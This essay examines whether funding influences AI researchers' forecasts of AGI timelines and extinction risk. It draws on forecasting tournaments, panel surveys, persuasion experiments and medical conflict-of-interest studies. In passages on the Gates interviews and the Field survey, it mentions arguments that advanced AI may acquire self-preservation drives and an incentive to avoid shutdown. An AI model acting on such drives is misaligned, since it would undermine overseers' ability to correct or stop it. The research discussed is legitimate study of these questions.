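The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

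The assumption makes these dates earlier than they would otherwise be. With an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, the overall probability by 2050 is about 40%, and it would reach 50% sometime in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they treat the median answers as if one person had given them. Waiting for a majority of the panel to agree may also add some years.

Even so, the panel is a better comparison for the Summit on Existential Security than the general researchers' survey is, because the Summit's attendees answered only about two months before the panel did. Their median date for AGI was 2033, 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts', even though the Summit's definition should be harder to satisfy because it includes physical jobs. People who attend existential risk meetings therefore seem to expect powerful AI much sooner than a broader group of experts does,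 and LEAP's experts are closer to its superforecasters than to the Summit's attendees.

The institute did not ask for AGI dates in the first wave, in summer 2025, but did ask how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Nine months of AI progress apparently narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters more than four months of argument did in 2022, although the two projects asked about different things.

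People also differ a lot within each group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The median expert's middle range for AGI spans 26 years, so a three-year difference between two groups' medians, such as 2047 versus 2050, means very little.

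The published summary of wave 8 groups all the experts together, without separating people who work on AI safety from the rest, or company staff from academics. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, did compare professions and found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. That is mild evidence against a large effect of working in industry, but it doesn't show whether funding has an effect, since a policy researcher might work for one of the funder's grantees or for a government. The institute could probably learn more by asking its panelists who pays them.

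### What the 23% meant

The launch post also said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. A forum user objected that the survey hadn't asked for that probability. It had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled each of three scenarios.

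A panelist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, although she sees no chance of a majority for "rapid". A panelist who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, and that otherwise nobody will, would also answer 23%. We therefore can't infer how likely rapid progress is from an average of such answers.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report, which now gives the result as a share of panelists. Panelists do answer the AGI question in wave 8 with a probability, but it is still a probability about the panel's opinion. Questions like these are useful for scoring because they can be settled without a dispute over definitions. They are less useful for finding out whether money affects beliefs, because a grantee can accurately predict what her colleagues will say while privately disagreeing with them.

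### Who pays for the forecasts

Open Philanthropy gave the institute about $6.3 million over three years for work on the science of forecasting, so the funder has paid for both the best comparison with superforecasters and the best-known survey of machine learning researchers.

This doesn't mean that superforecasters feel pressure to agree with the funder. Their 0.38% was far below Carlsmith's "more than 10%", and the institute published it. Carlsmith's estimate covers more than extinction, but the superforecasters' figure would still have disappointed a funder that wanted them to back up its staff. Clancy even calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for judging the risk of biological catastrophe. As with AI Impacts, the funder is more likely to influence which questions are asked than how they are answered.

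### Whose forecasts came true

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
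| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts' better record on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly.

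Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

Another set of forecasts comes from people who already expected fast progress. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, 421 people predicted what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI, one of the funder's larger grantees, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. Half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents with AI experience had five years or less.

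| Measure at the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
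| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This unusually worried group did fairly well on the benchmarks but badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Some of them had help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the FrontierMath score to about 24%.

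Within the group, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The later group's benchmark forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters, a dispute that one year of benchmark results can't settle.

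Cotra came third out of the 421, which suggests that the funder had a capable forecaster working on its 2020 timeline, though the ranking doesn't make that timeline's date correct.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares how well different groups predicted AI progress over 18 months. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that the funder has long supported, and sits on the LEAP panel. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July.

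Todd himself predicted faster AI progress than most of the panel did. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output. One person ranked the groups by judging a mixed set of predictions without a common scoring rule, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact order.

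In 2022, superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, but they may now expect faster progress than experts do. In wave 8, LEAP panelists forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd quotes AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, which is newer than the 2023 results people usually cite. More than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, among the results that mathematicians have since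 reached with substantial AI help.

A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of 2026. If the chance is the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 means a little over 2% a year, or about 4% by September 2026, which is a measure of how surprised these researchers should have been. LEAP's experts did somewhat better. Karger and colleagues report in the panel's main paper that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year, but for an easier milestone. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

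General researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts that 352 experts had made for AI Impacts in 2016 and judged them "just right" overall. Grace and colleagues found that researchers had meanwhile moved their expected dates later for 15 of the 2016 survey's 18 tasks and earlier for only 3. Researchers made these changes shortly before progress sped up. Any judgment of a group's forecasts therefore depends heavily on which years it covers.

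The boldest forecasts were somewhat too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026, with more data.

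### Why accuracy matters, and what it leaves open

People who suspect that funding distorts researchers' estimates usually mean that it makes the estimates less accurate. A gap between funded and unfunded researchers isn't enough to show this. If grantees expect AGI earlier than general researchers do, and AI advances keep arriving earlier than general researchers expect, then the general researchers' estimates are probably the less accurate ones.

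Grantees can be more accurate than other people and still be less accurate than they would have been without their grants. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2030, and that general researchers had predicted 2047 and grantees 2036. Funding moved the grantees' estimate three years closer to the correct date if they would otherwise have predicted 2039, but four years further from it if they would otherwise have predicted 2032. The grantees beat the general researchers by 11 years in both cases, so no scoring rule could distinguish them.

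A forecast's accuracy doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at it. A grantee who copies the funder's date gets the same score as one who reaches the same date after a year of work. Copying might show up in the errors, if grantees were wrong in the same direction and by the same amount as the funder. But forecasters who had all read Cotra's report would make the same errors even without funding.

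Motives are a poor guide to accuracy. By Todd's account, company leaders' predictions were closer than those of superforecasters, even though company leaders have the most obvious financial reason to predict fast progress and superforecasters have hardly any. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussing Cotra's report, once assumed that forecasters lean towards early dates because they want to live to see AGI, but later decided that the bias ran the other way. The reader concluded that guessing at motives instead of looking at track records is easy to justify and misleading.

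For timelines, the evidence so far fits Yudkowsky's complaint better than the suspicion that the funder's money makes people alarmist. Since Cotra gave medians of 2050 and then 2040, AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. No one has shown that those dates influenced grantees who privately expected AI sooner, but if they did, they probably made those grantees' forecasts less accurate.

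Forecasters can test their timelines against the many milestones on the way to powerful AI. Extinction has no comparable series of smaller events, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Survival is also very weak evidence for a low risk estimate. Suppose an observer in 2022 thought the superforecasters' 0.38% and the existential risk experts' 4.75% were equally likely to be the correct risk by 2100. If humanity were still around in 2100, the observer should raise the probability that the superforecasters were right from 50% to only about 51%.

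One alternative is to trust the risk estimates of people who forecast other things well. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their beliefs about long-term risks and found no significant correlation. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

Forecasters can also be scored on how well they predict warning signs. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did so. So even a group that was worried about extinction underestimated how soon a model could help an amateur create such a threat. A forecaster could get every question of this kind right and still be badly wrong about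 whether anyone will use a model to cause a catastrophe, or whether governments and companies will stop them.

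## Interviews and experiments on exposure to arguments

Researchers can't score forecasts of extinction, but they can study how people come to believe them. If people with nothing to gain arrive at safety researchers' estimates just by hearing the arguments, we don't need money to explain those estimates. If they hear the full arguments and remain unconcerned, either the field attracts unusual people or spending years in it changes their views.

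### What researchers had heard by 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from submissions to two big machine learning conferences. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes the 40- to 60-minute interviews, in which Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Most interviewees (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

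Gates asked interviewees about two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers wanted. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, because a system that is off can't achieve its goals. Interviewees were split on both. Some thought that normal AI development would solve the problem, or that testing would catch it before release. Others thought designers would not give a system such a goal.

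During their interviews, thirty people said at some point that humanity would never build AI with roughly human abilities, but nine of them later gave a date for it, usually more than 50 years away. Five or six months after the interviews, 51% of those who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

This suggests that the arguments can persuade machine learning researchers without a grant. But the interviewees were judging their own changes of mind, and we can't tell from "a lasting effect" whether anyone's risk estimate rose from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 20%. Because the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, many more researchers have probably heard the arguments by now.

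People can also be persuaded by the arguments without joining the field. Of the 55 people with a recorded answer about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those said they would need to learn more or to have a specific research question or incentives. A grant could supply the incentives, in which case the funder would be recruiting people whom the arguments had already partly persuaded.

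### Familiarity and concern

Field used transcripts of 42 of Gates's interviews to write a survey. An AI model, Claude, extracted the main objections to AI safety, and Field turned the top nine into statements that people could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. These are the average ratings for five of the statements:

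| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

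Academics and industry staff again gave similar answers, while safety researchers gave very different ones. But the safety column probably represents only seven or eight people. According to Field, 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, which would be about ten out of 111. However, the percentages for all the job categories fit a total of 86 much better, which would mean eight safety researchers, and every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests seven.

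Most of the safety researchers in the table came from one programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also paid for Field's research. ERA (2024) describes it as a paid, eight-week summer programme run by the former Existential Risks Alliance. Open Philanthropy funded it in January 2023 (Open Philanthropy, *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship*) and again in January 2024 (Good Ventures, *Existential Risk Alliance*, 2024), so most of these researchers were probably current or former grantees.

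Field's survey unintentionally compares grantees with other researchers. The gap between the two groups on the first statement is large, at 1.7 points out of a possible 4, but self-selection would produce a difference like this.

Field was more interested in what people knew. Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety:

- *the alignment problem*
- *scalable oversight*, or methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors
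- *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is
- *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed

A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. For instrumental convergence it was 63%, and for coherent extrapolated volition 77%.

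People who knew more about AI safety were slightly more worried. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Other comparisons show larger differences. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else, but the 15% is only three or four people.

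The handful of safety researchers might account for most of the correlation. If they scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on familiarity, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.3 points (both numbers are guesses), their presence would produce a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents. The finding would then show little more than that safety researchers know the vocabulary of AI safety.

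Knowing a term is also a poor measure of having encountered the idea. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, although most of them barely knew that term.

### Four short readings

Field concludes that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, explaining the arguments to people should make them more concerned, and the survey included an experiment that could test this. Software randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages, which took less than five minutes to read:

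- an excerpt from Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarising the worries about alignment
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an influential warning that focuses mostly on other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the control

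Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario had about the same effect as the news article. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

Field suggests that people hold robust worldviews and may get defensive. The experiment was also too small to detect anything but a big effect, and few people change their minds that much in five minutes. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points (another guess), a passage would have had to move its readers about 0.7 points more than the control did to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

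### Longer exposure

People do change their views when they read more and start with weaker opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave several pages of reading to American adults recruited online, and analysed the 815 who passed a comprehension test. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little or no effect. To check that their method could detect a change, they gave one randomly chosen group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. The 97 people in this group changed their views substantially. The average session lasted 38 minutes.

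Participants were randomly assigned to read the warnings, so self-selection can't explain the result. This is the clearest evidence that arguments about AI risk can raise concern by themselves. But the participants were members of the public, and they answered minutes after reading.

The Harvard event in March 2026 gives some idea of who moves most. The audience heard Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and then heard a moderator put objections to Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how 89 people's estimates changed over about an hour:

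| Had heard of the arguments before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The obvious explanation for the newcomers' larger shift is that the arguments were new to them. All four groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers didn't simply have more room to move. The "expert" row covers only ten people, two of whom changed their answer. There was no control group, Soares co-wrote the study, and some people may have felt that a higher answer was expected after such a talk, although the poll was anonymous.

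Changes of opinion that happen within an hour can fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI initially moved people's opinions by 12.9 percentage points, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted them again. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. But *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites earlier work in which conversations tailored to a person's own reasons durably weakened their belief in a conspiracy theory. Gates's interviews were also one-to-one conversations, so some of the lasting effects that people reported may be real, although a person can sincerely remember an interview as important after their opinion has drifted back.

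### Eighty hours of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute made the most thorough attempt to change people's minds, bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Eleven were "concerned", and eleven were "sceptics" who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

The funder paid for the study and was closely involved in it, as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) makes clear. The funder's staff recommended the first candidates for the concerned group, and the institute then searched more widely among safety researchers and generalists, including some at Epoch AI. Before the debate, the institute asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, the funder's co-founder, and other material that the funder's staff had recommended.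 Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, a UK government research agency and the funder. The two sides argued for eight weeks on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, usually with a moderator.

The project was close to a direct test of whether the funder's arguments persuade people. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

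| Probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's risk estimate began at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at about 170 times. Even this narrowing overstates how much the two groups persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. About as many sceptics lowered their estimates as raised them.

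By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. The sceptics rejected the case for worry mainly because they thought that killing everyone is very hard, that many separate things would have to go wrong, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants were more willing to trust an argument with several steps.

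The two sides agreed more than one would expect from their headline estimates. The median participant on each side gave around a 90% chance that AI would beat humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a massive fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics mostly expected any disaster to come much later. A survey that asks only about this century can therefore fail to distinguish people who think AI is very dangerous in the long run from people who think it is harmless.

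The sceptics had probably read more about AI risk than most of the people in Field's survey, and they still put the risk at about 1 in 800, which is a serious problem for the idea that scepticism is just unfamiliarity. Their estimate is also some evidence against crude pressure from funders, because the funder paid for their time. However, their pay didn't depend on their answers, and none of them needed a grant renewed.

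However, the institute had picked these people because they were still sceptical after the tournament, in which Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. So the study shows how people respond to arguments that have already failed to convince them. Someone hearing the arguments for the first time, such as a 20-year-old on a first course, might react very differently. Researchers in adversarial collaborations in other fields don't usually convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that their beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

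### Does reading cause concern, or concern cause reading?

Field's correlation could arise because people who don't know the arguments see no reason to worry, or because those who aren't worried don't read about the risks. Some of the familiarity could also come from the job, since people who spend a summer at a safety fellowship pick up its vocabulary.

The experiment by Hou and colleagues shows that reading can cause concern, at least briefly and among the public. No study here measures whether concern also leads people to read, but it would be surprising if it didn't. People mostly come across a phrase like "coherent extrapolated volition" by choosing to read about AI safety.

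Before the talk, people in the Harvard audience who had heard a great deal about the arguments were no more worried than those who had heard little, which seems to contradict both explanations. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and newcomers who do that are probably more worried than most newcomers. This could hide a link between familiarity and concern in the wider population.

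The most plausible account combines the two. As in Trammell's model, people who find the first arguments convincing go on to read more, while the rest drop out. Later arguments have much less effect on anyone. If this is right, the funder persuades people mostly through introductory courses and student fellowships, and relatively little through reports aimed at established researchers. A study that starts measuring people's views when they get their first research grant would miss most of the persuasion.

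### One text and several years

Field's null result came from five minutes of reading, which is very little evidence about the effect of several years in a community. The result therefore doesn't show that arguments don't matter, or that something else must explain safety researchers' high estimates.

Small effects can add up. Suppose that one article moves readers by 0.05 points on Field's scale. With the same guess about how much people vary, an experiment would need about 4,000 people per group to detect this reliably. If every article had the same effect and none of the effects faded, someone who read 34 of them would move 1.7 points, the whole distance between academics and safety researchers. Neither assumption is realistic. The Harvard results suggest that later arguments have less effect, and opinions drift back when nobody repeats the case, although in a community somebody usually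 does.

Members of a community also get replies to their objections. A respondent who thought Aschenbrenner's scenario extrapolated naively from a graph had nobody to argue with, whereas a fellow can raise the same objection with colleagues and hear several answers.

Researchers also hear each other's estimates. A forum commenter noticed that the reading on AI given to participants in the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. The existential risk experts' median was very close to that, at 4.75%. This could be a coincidence, and the superforecasters' far lower median shows that the list didn't pull everyone towards 5%.

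Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants on both sides which events by 2030 would most change their minds. For each group, one of the most informative was whether their own peers had changed their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take it as a sign of new evidence, but some people may simply defer to their friends. A grantee whose colleagues all moved towards the funder's estimate might follow them for either reason, without thinking about the funder.

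### How much agreement is worth

If safety researchers have learned from the same texts and from each other, a survey of 59 of them contains fewer than 59 independent opinions. A standard formula gives the effective number:

```
effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)
```

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. Let s² be the variance of one person's error. The average of n people's estimates has an error variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent people's estimates has an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

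If the errors of the 59 respondents from the Summit on Existential Security correlate at 0.3, their answers count as about three independent opinions (59/18.4). The 0.3 is invented, because nobody has measured this correlation, and the result depends heavily on it. A correlation of 0.1 would give about nine independent opinions, and 0.05 would give about fifteen.

Surveying more people adds few independent opinions if their answers are correlated. As the number of respondents grows, the effective number of independent opinions approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.3 even a million respondents would count as fewer than four independent ones. This also applies to general machine learning researchers, who share textbooks, conferences and assumptions. The much larger survey of this group measures their views precisely, but its 1,321 answers on extinction may represent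 far fewer independent opinions.

People can disagree widely and still share an error, so it can make sense to treat the Summit's attendees as three people even though their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. If a popular but wrong argument had added 15 points to everyone's estimate, the answers would be just as spread out as before. Given the attendees' standard deviation of 24 points, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a shared error of typically about 16 points in either direction. Readers who find that too large can use a lower correlation.

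Shared reading can also make people more accurate. If it halved the size of everyone's errors and the correlation stayed the same, the 59 attendees would be as informative as about thirteen independent people who hadn't done the reading. The formula measures only how much agreement adds, and a small, well-informed group may still be the best group to ask.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that agreement between people who rely on a common source can still support a claim, because each person can assess it with their own judgement and background knowledge and might have rejected it. For example, suppose ten mathematicians independently check the same proof, and each has an even chance of spotting a mistake if there is one. The chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000, so their agreement is strong evidence even though they all got the proof from the same place.

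If safety researchers checked arguments this carefully, their errors would be less correlated. A grantee who has worked through Carlsmith's six premises and put her own probability on each gives a better second opinion than one who only remembers his final estimate. But arguments about AI risk are harder to check than a proof, and people who check them and find them unconvincing tend to leave the field or never enter it, so we would have to count those people too. The institute's eleven sceptics had read much of the same material as the people they were arguing with, but no survey of safety researchers would have included them.

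## Studies of funding and opinion in medicine and economics

Nobody has matched AI researchers' estimates to records of their funding, but medical researchers and economists have made similar comparisons in their own fields. They found large gaps and debated the causes.

### Two disputes about drug safety

In the mid-1990s, doctors disagreed about whether calcium-channel blockers, which treat high blood pressure, were safe. *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (Stelfox et al., 1998) examined English-language articles on the dispute published over about a year and a half. The researchers classified each article as supportive of the drugs, neutral or critical. They also asked the articles' authors about their financial relationships with the makers of these drugs and of competing products.

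A similar dispute broke out in 2007, when a study that pooled earlier trials linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. Wang, McCoy and colleagues (2010), in *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone*, found 202 articles that commented on the risk, by 180 lead authors. One reviewer recorded the authors' financial ties and electronically hid them from two others, who rated each article's position. The two raters disagreed on 41 of 404 items and settled these by discussion.

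In both disputes, people who defended the drug were much more likely to have ties to its makers:

| Study | Kind of tie | Supporters with ties | Critics with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelfox and colleagues | Makers of calcium-channel blockers | 96% | 37% |
| Stelfox and colleagues | Any drug company | 100% | 43% |
| Wang and colleagues | Maker of rosiglitazone | 87% | 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | Any drug company | 94% | 28% |

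Neutral authors in the first study fell in between, with 60% having ties to the drugs' makers.

These percentages compare the funding of people with different opinions. A study of AI researchers would probably compare the opinions of people with different funding, which is also possible with the rosiglitazone numbers. Of the 96 authors who took a side, 40 had ties to the drug's maker, and 27 of those (68%) defended its safety. Only 4 of the 56 without such ties (7%) defended it. This leaves out the 84 neutral authors, but the gap is far larger than any in the surveys of AI researchers by employer, except the one between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and everyone else.

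*Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors’ Positions on Harms of Varenicline* reports a similar result for another drug, varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. Of the articles that disclosed industry funding or ties, 84% were positive about the drug overall, compared with 33% of those that declared no conflict.

### Did the money or the opinion come first?

The ethicist Arthur Schafer, writing for the university teachers' association CAUT, points out that Stelfox and colleagues couldn't establish whether companies paid authors who then wrote favourable articles, or hired authors who had already written them. Wang and colleagues have the same problem, and acknowledge that people who already like a drug may be more likely to form relationships with its maker. If the company had hired 87% of the drug's existing supporters and 20% of its existing critics, the study would have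 found the same result even though no one's opinion had changed.

Medical training could also explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues note that endocrinologists, who treat diabetes, are more likely than cardiologists to have ties to the makers of these drugs. Cardiologists may also worry more about heart attacks, and endocrinologists more about controlling blood sugar. The two could therefore disagree about rosiglitazone because of their training, while only one of them has a conflict of interest to declare. This effect of shared exposure would be at least as strong in AI safety, where grantees have often taken the same courses.

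Payments from rival companies can partly test whether authors are loyal to whoever pays them, because loyal authors should be harder on a competitor's drug. According to Schafer, authors in the 1998 study with ties to competing manufacturers were *less* critical of calcium-channel blockers than authors with no ties. This looks more like general sympathy for drug companies, or for drugs, than loyalty to one company. Wang and colleagues couldn't run this test properly because 82% of the authors with ties to makers of the main rival drug, pioglitazone, also had ties to the maker of rosiglitazone.

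*Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, which covers trials of two competing diabetes drugs, found that results tended to favour a drug when its maker sponsored the trial and were less favourable when a competitor did. General sympathy for industry can't explain that pattern, but selection could, since each company can choose investigators, doses and comparison drugs that suit it.

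A company can also distort the evidence by withholding some of it, even if every result it publishes is honest. Schafer gives the example of 20 studies of a new drug, 6 positive and 14 negative. If 12 of the negative studies never appear in print, a doctor who reads everything published will find 6 positive studies and 2 negative ones. Similarly, a funded AI safety organisation could publish its alarming estimates and withhold the reassuring ones, or the reverse. An anonymous survey of its staff might reveal this, but a review of its publications would not.

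### Who changed their minds, and who was right?

Wang and colleagues also report their rosiglitazone results separately for articles published before and after July 2007, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put its most serious kind of warning on the drug, about possible heart risks. Among articles that took a side, the share defending the drug's safety fell from 22% to 5% when the authors had no ties to its maker, but only from 75% to 69% when they had ties. Authors with ties may have responded less to bad news, but the evidence is weak because only 17 of the earlier articles took a side and different people wrote the later ones.

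The idea is still worth borrowing, because a big surprise can show whose opinions respond to evidence. For instance, someone could compare how far grantees and other researchers moved their timelines after the release of ChatGPT. If grantees moved theirs only when the funder did, that would be more suspicious than a gap between the groups in any one year.

Later evidence gave some support to the authors with ties on rosiglitazone. The 2007 analysis had found 43% higher odds of a heart attack, with a margin of error from 3% to 98%. A long trial called RECORD then found no increase. The FDA asked for an independent re-examination of that trial, and *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that the re-examination confirmed the original findings. One trial doesn't settle the matter, but a reader who ignored every author with ties would have dismissed most of the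 people whose views matched its result.

### Using the medical methods on AI researchers

Both medical studies rated what people had published, so nobody could skew the opinions in the sample by declining to answer a survey. This would be an advantage in AI, where Thomas Dietterich and others refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because they disliked its questions. Many of these people have written about AI risk, and a rater could classify their views even if they would never give numerical estimates. But published articles contain only what people are willing to say in public, so a study of this kind can't distinguish a researcher who has changed her mind from one who has stopped voicing her opinion.

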